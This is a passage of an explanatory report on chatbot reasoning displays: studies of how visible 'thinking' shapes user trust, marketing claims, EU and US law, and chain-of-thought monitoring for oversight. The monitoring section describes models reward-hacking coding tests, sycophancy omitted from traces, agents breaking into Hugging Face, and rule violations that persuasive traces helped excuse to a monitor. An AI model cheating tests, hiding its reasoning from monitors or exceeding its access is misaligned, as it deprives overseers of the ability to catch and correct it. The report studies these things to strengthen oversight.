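The amount of work people thought the site had done doesn't fully explain how much they valued it. In a third experiment, some participants read that the site was preparing to search 100 sites, saw the names, and then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. They guessed that it had searched about 53 sites, compared with 28 for people who had watched the changing list, but they rated its value lower (4.49 compared with 5.13).

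The researchers also varied how many sites the service said it had searched, and told participants the number.

| Sites searched | Value with bar only | Value with changing list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 4.65 |
| 36 | 4.47 | 5.16 |

The list raised ratings overall, and the number of sites made no significant difference. Buell and Norton conclude that the display mattered but the amount of work did not. The second conclusion calls for some caution. In the table, the list added 0.69 points with 36 sites but only 0.21 with 3, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. With 116 participants, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a modest benefit from showing more work.

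The effect reversed when the result was poor. On a mock dating site, people waited 15 or 30 seconds and then saw a "perfect match" with a compatibility score of 96.4% and an attractive, average or unattractive photo. Among people who waited 15 seconds and saw an unattractive photo, those who had watched the site work rated it 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who had watched only a progress bar.

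A reasoning display resembles the changing list, since its text moves while the user waits. But people can tell when they dislike a photo, while a chatbot's wrong answer often looks right. Visible effort would therefore count against a chatbot only when users notice a bad answer.

### Invented thoughts

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an empty reasoning display. In the study, 234 people in the United States described two personal problems to a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT: a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had brought up difficult feelings. Two of the three groups saw a panel with one or two sentences of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion appeared. The third group saw only the suggestion.

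GPT-4o wrote the "thinking" from a prompt for a first-person statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, "not the exact reply". The statements stressed empathy for one group and expertise for another. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from a separate prompt, which was the same for all three groups, so the statements had no part in producing them.

One participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. According to the panel, the chatbot aimed to rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", though nothing in the experiment had directed the model to any studies. The chatbot suggested setting aside regular time each week for calls or visits.

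| Rating | Empathy statement | Expertise statement | No statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Would use it again (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Compared with no statement, the empathy statements significantly raised responsiveness and warmth, and the expertise statements significantly raised understanding and trust. The differences in competence and in willingness to use the chatbot again could be due to chance. The trust result is only partly about trust, because three of its four questions were about whether the chatbot had understood the participant's goals, needs and intentions.

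Some participants' comments show that they took the panel for a record of the chatbot's actual processing. One wrote that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". Another said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence", although the researchers had fixed the display at five seconds. Cox and colleagues call visible thinking a form of "self-presentation", comparing it to the ways people manage the impression they make on others.

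The statements also disappointed some people. One participant had expected a "strategic, personalized response" and found the suggestion minimal and basic. Others called the empathy patronising or fake, or resented the wait.

Only the groups with a panel had the five-second display, so the wait and the animation may explain part of the difference from the third group. They cannot explain why empathy and expertise statements had different effects, since both groups waited equally long. Cox and colleagues showed that text unconnected with an answer can improve people's impression of a chatbot, but not that it works as well as genuine reasoning, because no group saw a real trace or a summary of one. Palod and colleagues' exam study offers a hint, since more participants said an explanation by a model that had never seen the working helped them understand than said the same about the real trace.

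The researchers also did not measure whether anyone judged the advice better. Willingness to use the chatbot again, the rating most closely related to a company's income, did not change significantly. So the experiment is better evidence that empty text makes a chatbot likeable than that it brings customers back.

### Waiting and streaming

A reasoning display also gives users something to watch while they wait, so part of its appeal may have nothing to do with its content. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, but neither tested reasoning traces. One varied how long people waited for an answer to start, and the other compared answers that appeared gradually with answers that appeared all at once.

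In Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues' *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. Each waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply. The software held back the finished words, so the model did no extra work during the longer waits. The screen showed a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label.

People who waited 2 seconds for replies rated them 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also found the replies less useful than the 9-second group did. Neither trust nor the number of requests people sent differed significantly. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical fault, especially after 20 seconds.

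Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some replies, but they also see a risk of deception. They cite a classification of misleading designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which pauses or staged text simulate mental effort. Users cannot check how long a model really needed, so the researchers recommend that developers who use timing to influence people disclose this or let users control the timing. They also mention an earlier study in which the message "Analyzing your request..." made a chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy. That message would fit any request, much like the dummy text in the proposed test.

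In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by reusing, at random, some of a model's earlier answers to the same question. New answers appeared gradually on screen and took a median of 4.3 seconds to arrive, while reused ones took 0.3 seconds.

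The researchers had decisive votes, those choosing one answer over the other, on both versions of 265 texts. The texts won 57% of these votes when they unfolded and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call the instant version complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Since the words were the same, these criticisms of substance came from the delivery or from differences in the voters and rival answers. The random draw makes the second explanation unlikely. When the researchers compared new and reused answers to the same question, reuse lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 points.

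Most of these questions were short and common, such as what the capital of France is, and the ten most frequent accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for reuse. An instant answer also usually stood beside one that was still appearing, so the difference was obvious. When both answers appeared instantly, voters still liked them less than answers that appeared gradually, but by a smaller margin.

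Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Voters may think an unfolding answer took more effort, as with the travel site, or they may find it easier to read. The data can't show which explanation is right. In 324,029 conversations, voters gave no detectable extra credit to answers that unfolded more slowly, and each doubling of the first wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. That agrees with Buell and Norton's finding that longer waits did not raise value. It is harder to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' ratings, although their participants had no second answer to compare.

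Reasoning models on compar:IA show their reasoning in a panel above the answer, but the researchers did not compare answers with and without the panel. The two studies suggest a risk for anyone who makes that comparison. If a real trace scrolls for ten seconds and the dummy trace appears in one second, users may prefer the real trace because of the movement.

### "Thinking", "aha" and other names

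The name given to the box that shows an AI's reasoning is part of the display too. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that imply abilities the programmer has yet to demonstrate. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, McDermott says that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone agreed that it carried out some part of understanding.

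A chatbot could follow that advice by labelling the box "text written before the answer". Users would then have to decide for themselves whether the text explained the answer, whereas the label "thinking" implies that it does.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people react to language "in a way that is very anthropomorphizing". Kambhampati was harsher about explanations that treat a model's reasoning text as thinking: "A fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory."

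In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues call the reasoning text a "derivational trace", a neutral term. They point out that DeepSeek's researchers presented R1's "aha moment" as one of its most impressive behaviours, and that later studies searched traces for similar phrases and treated them as signs of reflection. They consider it dangerous to deliberately make the text look more human, because readers often can't check the accompanying answer.

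Companies are more responsible for some of the human-sounding language than for the rest. A model can pick up "hmm" and "wait a minute" from its training data without anyone at the company asking for them, but the company alone chooses the label on the box that displays the reasoning. It also largely controls the voice of a summary, because it writes the summarising model's instructions.

Cox and colleagues' participants responded to wording. Several who saw empathy statements compared the chatbot to a friend, and several who saw expertise statements compared it to a textbook or a search engine. But both kinds of statement used "I" and appeared in a thinking panel, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first person or the word "thinking". Cox and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people rated a social chatbot more highly after reading an introduction, whether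 it presented the chatbot as an intelligent being or as a machine. A plainer label might therefore reduce a product's appeal less than a company fears.

Some sceptics accept words like "reasoning" and "thinking". Willison disliked "reasoning" when o1 came out, because it has no robust definition for language models, but thought it did "an adequate job". Quanta Magazine's essay ends with a comparison to horsepower, which misleads nobody because everyone knows the engine contains no horses. Many chatbot users don't have that kind of understanding of "thinking".

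### What experts have said about sales and performance

Several experts have called reasoning features marketing, but often they were not criticizing the text shown to users. Soon after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wrote that an AI system "is not 'thinking'" but processing and running predictions, and that giving the impression that such systems are human was "cheap snake oil and marketing". The blogger Niklas quotes the post from Ars Technica. Delangue's complaint is about the name, and would apply equally to a product that hid all its reasoning and showed only a message that it was thinking. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, since it hosts open models that compete with OpenAI's.

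GZERO Media (2024) made a similar point on 17 September, describing words such as "thinking" and "reasoning" as "a common marketing technique" among AI companies. One of its interviewees, Sevilla, thought o1's release seemed to coincide with OpenAI's attempt to raise its valuation, reportedly to around $150 billion. Even if Sevilla was right, investors' interest in o1 would not show whether its reasoning summaries helped users.

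In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that some people claim abilities for models because the claims might eventually come true, and added, "That's not science. That is investment." He does not deny that the models work, and said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the unit distance proof. Bubeck of OpenAI replied to such critics that it was more productive to discuss what the models can do. Both men's remarks, like Bubeck's answer to the Apple researchers, concern the models' abilities and leave open whether the displayed text is a sales device.

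The most directly relevant remarks came from OpenAI's own staff. Brown recalled how people reacted to seeing o1's chain of thought live, and the representative promised that the o3-mini summaries would make users more confident. These remarks show that people at OpenAI knew the display made an impression, but not that they would have been content with one that had no real content.

### Persuasion, intent and information

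A display that persuades users is poor evidence that the company designed it to persuade them. Reasoning models need time, and a screen that stayed blank for a minute might look like a fault, as the 20-second wait did to some of Tan and colleagues' participants. A company would have reason to show something during that minute even if it had never heard of the labour illusion. Better evidence of intent might be an internal test in which a company kept wording that raised ratings after learning that it made users worse at spotting errors.

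Good intentions would not remove the problem, however. The participant who thought the chatbot had used reliable sources was mistaken regardless of why the panel was there.

Showing customers a real process can also inform and please them while benefiting the business. In laboratory studies, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found that customers who could watch employees work thought they worked harder, appreciated them more and valued the service more. Employees who could see their customers were more willing to make an effort.

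The chatbot equivalent is a log of actions, which users can check and which may also make the product look hardworking. Even an accurate log can give too good an impression, because users may be more impressed if the chatbot read thirty pages than if it read three, although the extra pages may have added nothing to the answer.

Statements of intention are much closer to pure marketing, since users cannot check them and Cox and colleagues found that even invented ones improved people's impression of the chatbot. Reasoning summaries fall somewhere between logs and statements of intention because they often contain both, along with arguments about the question.

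The commercial value of the text also depends on whether anyone reads it. If Kilpatrick is right about how few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, most of the text there can have little marketing effect, though a moving status line or the label "thinking" could still affect people who never open them.

Companies could test this by removing the statements of intention from some users' summaries while leaving the arguments, sources and actions in place. If those users trusted the chatbot less but caught just as many of its mistakes, the statements had been serving as marketing.

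## Reading traces to supervise models

AI companies also read their models' reasoning traces to check for misbehavior. A trace can reveal misbehavior even if it is too incomplete to show a user how the model reached an answer.

### The user and the overseer

A chatbot user reads one trace, or a summary of one, to understand or check an answer, while an overseer scans thousands or millions of traces for signs of misconduct, such as cheating on a test or using a computer system without permission. Most overseers are software. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one advanced AI model typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system with several layers: software looks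 for warning patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can study a full transcript and decide whether a person should step in.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is behaving as intended. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because an overseer can learn that a model cheated without knowing everything that led it to cheat.

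Suppose a company gives a coding model 10,000 tasks. On 100 of them, the model cheats by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and in 60 of those cases its reasoning trace mentions the plan. A user who receives one of the other 40 programs and reads its trace will be misled. But an overseer who reads all the traces has 60 cases, enough to discover the cheating and fix the tests.

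Reading more traces also helps the overseer. If each trace has a 25% chance of revealing a bad habit, the chance that at least one of ten reveals it is about 94%. But more traces won't help if the model never writes about an influence, and they barely helped with some of Zaman and Srivastava's hints. And if a model does something harmful only once, the overseer has only one chance to spot it in a trace.

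METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggested that they might. METR considers full faithfulness a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. It prefers to think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, the plan is worth investigating even if half of the surrounding steps had no effect on the model's answer. However, a trace with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that the model did nothing wrong.

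### What the 2025 position paper asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for supervising models this way. The 41 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the British institute, METR and several other organisations. They gave two reasons to expect traces to be revealing. A hard task can require more consecutive steps than a model can perform without writing, so the model has to write out a complicated plan. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, although the researchers consider this tendency less dependable.

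They acknowledged that some harmful acts may take little reasoning, and that nothing guarantees people will always be able to understand the text. They therefore recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods. Their requests to developers were specific:

- Develop tests of monitorability. These could measure how readable the traces are, how well a model performs without writing anything, whether changing a trace changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.
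- Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards.
- Take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a company could go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training.

In their last request, the researchers allowed that a company might reasonably accept slightly less monitorability if directly training the reasoning text made the model behave much better.

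OpenAI has done much of what the paper asked. It published a set of tests in December 2025, and in April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that includes an evaluation by UK AISI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it also tests monitorability during training and before deployment.

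*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier measurement, in which a language model rates whether a reader can follow each trace (legibility) and whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage). Users would want both, but neither establishes that a trace is faithful.

Sceptics about AI "thinking" can also support monitoring. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) endorsed the position paper, though he called such monitoring imperfect and cited Kambhampati, who rejects the idea that traces are thoughts.

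### How much a monitor gains from the trace

Korbak and colleagues reported that when models exploit flaws in their tests, their traces often include phrases that reveal it, such as "Let's hack". They cited a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that a monitor that reads traces can catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that checks only actions.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed something in the model's situation and checked whether the monitor could detect the change's effect on the model's behaviour. Others used problems with only a few possible solution methods and checked whether the monitor could identify the one the model had used. A third group covered behaviour that researchers could measure independently, such as cheating on a coding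 task.

OpenAI's score, called g-mean², penalises both missed misconduct and false alarms. In its basic form, it is a product of two rates:

g-mean² = share of misconduct flagged × share of innocent runs cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 98% of honest work scores 0.78. In the invented example of 10,000 tasks, this monitor would raise 80 correct alarms and 198 false ones. About seven alarms in ten would be wrong, but staff would read 278 transcripts instead of 10,000. Korbak and colleagues add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

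In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on a task about sycophancy, or going along with a user to please them. This kind of influence matters particularly to chatbot users, and Gema and colleagues also found that traces often omit it.

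OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had affected the answer. Monitors got more information from the models' new chains of thought than from their replies alone. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user" but reveal more in their reasoning. A company's monitor can therefore see admissions that a user asking the same question does not get.

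Traces have also helped investigators after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts would have greatly hindered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Business Today reported that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the breach. That system also draws on internal activity and tool use, so the replay doesn't show how much the traces contributed. OpenAI also already knew what had happened when it ran the test.

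Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a simulated security scenario run by UK AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full trace. OpenAI didn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the trace, so we can't tell from this one comparison how common the problem is. A plausible argument in the trace may have persuaded the monitor to excuse the action, much as explanations led the AI judges of image questions to reject fewer wrong answers. Two models from the same family may also share blind spots.

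A better monitor cannot always compensate for a poor trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with rewards that favoured behaviour their designers did not want. Monitors missed much of that behaviour. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised two versions of g-mean² by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, because the stronger monitor helped only where the trace contained relevant information.

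A monitor can also fail on a faithful trace if the task is too hard for it to judge. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports this problem on a security task, where a jury of language models struggled even with the reference answer. The paper acknowledges that human specialists or better tools might do well on the same traces. It recommends that researchers always state which monitor they tested, since a trace that is clear to a security engineer may mean little to a general-purpose model or a customer.

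### Whether showing traces to users spoils them

OpenAI gave monitoring as one of its reasons for hiding o1's traces in 2024. Korbak and colleagues set out the argument in more detail. If companies displayed traces, users could notice and report problems, but companies would worry about lawsuits and bad publicity over their contents, and might train models to write traces that "look safe". If training penalises the wording of a trace while still rewarding the result, a model may keep the bad behaviour but stop writing the words that revealed it. The researchers made no recommendation for or against display.

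There is evidence for the last step. In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, one of the paper's lead authors said Baker's work suggested that using a trace monitor to reward a model during training makes its traces less monitorable. Displaying traces could also affect training indirectly. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its traces, their preferences about the traces may influence their ratings.

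The earlier steps are less certain, because a company can display a trace without training it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies can also train traces that they never display. OpenAI disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would do damage, and aims to avoid applying it.

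The effect also depends on what the training rewards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

information gained = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its answer. If a reader of the trace can then predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trace supplied about 0.53 bits of information. Text such as "Comparing sources. Checking the details." fits either answer, so it supplies no information. The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable in different ways, and it improved all three.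 A trace that merely announced the answer in advance would score well without giving any reason, but the researchers also found that their training made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

Showing traces to users does give a company an incentive to train them to look good, but the harm comes from that training, which the company could decline to do. Giving users a summary and overseers the raw trace removes much of the incentive. If customers dislike the tone, the company can change the summarising model's instructions and leave the trace alone. Some pressure remains because the same model writes the trace and the answer, so training it to write pleasant answers may also change the trace.

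The drawback is that users cannot check the summary against the trace. The company's monitoring doesn't make up for this, because it is meant to detect misconduct by the model. In the flu jab example, a monitor would have no reason to flag "Instructions: mention our clinic", since the model was following its operator's instructions, but the user would still want to know about them.

Outside reviewers could compare a sample of summaries with the traces and publish an error rate. This private access would not expose the company to the public embarrassment that the argument depends on. But even official reviewers may face restrictions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

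### Less reasoning to show

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. UK AISI sees a similar trend in its testing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

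This also affects users, because a display based on a trace can show only the work that the model wrote down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* argues that, in general, a sparser chain of thought makes it harder to understand what a model is trying to do.

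Users might not notice the change, because a second model writes the summary and can produce a fluent paragraph from a few words as easily as from several pages. A count of reasoning tokens beside the summary would show how much text was summarized, but a low count could mean either that the question was easy or that the model did more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Companies could have models write out more of their reasoning. In 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could come close to a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. The extra computation is part of what OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". Nobody has tested whether users would also learn more from the longer traces.

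Overseers inside a company can partly compensate for less detailed traces by examining a model's internal activity. Users can't, so as models write down less, the log of actions makes up more of what users can check.

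## What the law asks of an explanation or a claim of transparency

The EU's AI Act and data protection law give people a right to an explanation of some decisions that AI systems make about them, but neither requires a chatbot to show its reasoning to its users. Consumer law limits what companies can say to sell a product. A lender could offer a reasoning display as the explanation for a decision, and an AI company could advertise one as a view of the model's thinking.

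### Information for the organisations that use a system

The AI Act puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires makers to design such a system so that it is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that uses a credit model is a deployer, but the customer it turns down is not, nor is someone at home asking a chatbot about a flu jab.

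A trace might help a loan officer interpret a refusal, but the officer would need to know how often the model wrongly refuses people and whether its written reasons have proved reliable, which a trace of one case can't show. Makers must also supply instructions for use, and the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists techniques for explaining outputs among the ways to comply. If the maker offers a reasoning display as one of these techniques, the instructions should describe it accurately, for example as a summary by a second model.

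Article 13 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore buy a system launched in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 13 applying.

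The part of the Act relevant to most chatbot users is Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission. They can do this without explaining any of the systems' answers.

### A person's right to an explanation

*Article 86* lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on output from the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision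 making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply to Annex III until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right to an explanation yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that lawmakers left its date alone when they moved others. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the whole Act, so the right may not apply to those systems. Until a court settles these points, the older data protection right is safer to rely on.

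That right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It is narrower than Article 86 in one respect, since it covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with an AI's help.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the GDPR right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

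The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and had to tell her which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the account it gave her, the company had to explain the difference.

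A raw reasoning trace of several thousand words could fail this test because it is not concise. A summary or post-hoc explanation may be easy to read, but it could fail because the words "actually applied" require a record of how the system reached the result, not just a good argument for it. In effect, the Court requires the strong claim to be true, whereas the modest one is often enough for a company selling a chatbot.

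### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan. The lender's system, built on a language model, refuses her, and the lender sends her the trace: "Income 2,400, rent 900. Card debt 3,100. Two late payments last year. Five months in job, short. Looks risky. Decline."

| What an explanation should tell her | What the trace tells her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the system used | Income, rent, debt, late payments, time in job | Her postcode, which was also in the file |
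| How the system used them | That it found her application risky | Which facts counted, and how much |
| What part the AI played | Nothing | Whether an employee reviewed the refusal |
| What would have changed the result | Nothing | Whether paying off the card would help |

The trace is still useful to her. If she has been in her job for fifteen months, she can see that the lender has the wrong figure and ask it to correct the file. But she might decide to wait until she has been in the job longer and then reapply, which may be a mistake.

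The Court suggested a better kind of explanation, saying the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by running the same application with and without one fact changed, much as researchers add and remove hints. In this example, it runs each version 20 times.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
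|---|---|
| As submitted | 19 |
| Fifteen months in job instead of five | 17 |
| No late payments | 6 |
| Different postcode | 8 |

The late payments and the postcode mattered most, and her time in the job made little difference. The postcode could stand in for ethnic origin, so she may have grounds for complaint that the trace would never have shown her. Barez and colleagues warn that in legal work, plausible reasoning could mask biases a model learned in training.

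This method shows only the effects of the changes the lender tries, so it can miss facts that matter in combination. It also works only if the lender tests the same version of the model that made the decision. But it doesn't require the trace, which the lender may not have. A lender using a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic gets at most a summary.

A lender can't refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer should see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. It also said the customer could use her right of access to get the credit profile itself. By the same reasoning, a loan applicant might be able to ask for any information about her in a trace, even if the trace explains the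 decision badly.

### Reports to the AI Office

According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to send the AI Office the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues requested. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

A regulator could learn from this reporting that a new model writes down less of its reasoning, but the reporting does not give users an explanation. A company could file an accurate report on monitorability and still show its customers a poor summary. The code is also weaker than a statute. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although companies can show that they comply with the Act by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

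The July amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The Office can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If it asked how often a company's summaries leave out something important, the company could be fined for a misleading answer. A user who got a misleading answer to the same question would have to rely on consumer law.

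### When "see how it thinks" would mislead

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, or likely to affect their choices about the product. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans commercial claims that are likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A claim can break the directive even if every statement in it is accurate, because the overall presentation can still deceive. Neither rule requires proof that the company meant to mislead anyone.

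The analysis below applies these general tests to an invented slogan, "See how it thinks". It is not based on a regulator's case against a reasoning display, and it does not establish whether such a case exists.

A regulator would need to find out what people take the slogan to mean. Some may read "thinks" as a figure of speech, while others may expect to see the real reasons for an answer. The regulator could show the advertisement to one group and a version saying "Read a summary of its notes" to another, then ask both whether the reasoning text shows why the chatbot answered as it did. If 55% of the first group and 20% of the second said yes, the slogan would account for about 35 percentage points of the misunderstanding. Existing studies provide only limited evidence, such as comments from participants in Cox and colleagues' study who took invented statements for a record of the chatbot's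 work.

The regulator would also have to show that the message is false or unsupported for the product on sale. Hint experiments on open-weight models would raise suspicion but not prove that a particular company's summaries mislead. The regulator could demand the company's raw traces and summaries and run the same tests on the company's models. The easiest case to prove would be a panel whose text had no part in producing the answer, like the one in that experiment.

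The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims are material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions, which would help its case. But people who saw invented thinking were not significantly more willing to use the chatbot again, so a company could argue that the display does not affect anyone's decision. The company's own product tests could disprove this if they showed that the display brought in subscribers.

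Anthropic could point to the caveat about faithfulness in its 2025 announcement, which would help its defence if customers had read that far. A warning in developer documentation would help much less with someone who saw only an advertisement. Mistral AI's promise of traceable conclusions is easier to test than a slogan about thinking, because it is specific and allows no exceptions. But Mistral made that promise to business customers, and the EU directive protects consumers, so a bank would need to base a complaint on a different law.

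### Proposals for access and labelling

*Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving different groups different access to a model's reasoning. Academic and non-commercial researchers would get raw traces under agreements that forbid redistribution, with an ethics review for sensitive subjects. Businesses would buy licences priced by their size, how much they used the model and how risky the use was. The public would get a short, numbered account of the reasoning and a bold warning that it may be wrong. Agencies such as the FTC and the AI Office would oversee the system and penalise violations.

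Researchers have the strongest case for access because they need raw traces to test whether the text faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. But the proposal lists building small models among their purposes, and companies hide traces largely to prevent distillation, which means training other models on them. A contract also cannot undo a leak. A company would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and a journalist or an independent developer might not qualify.

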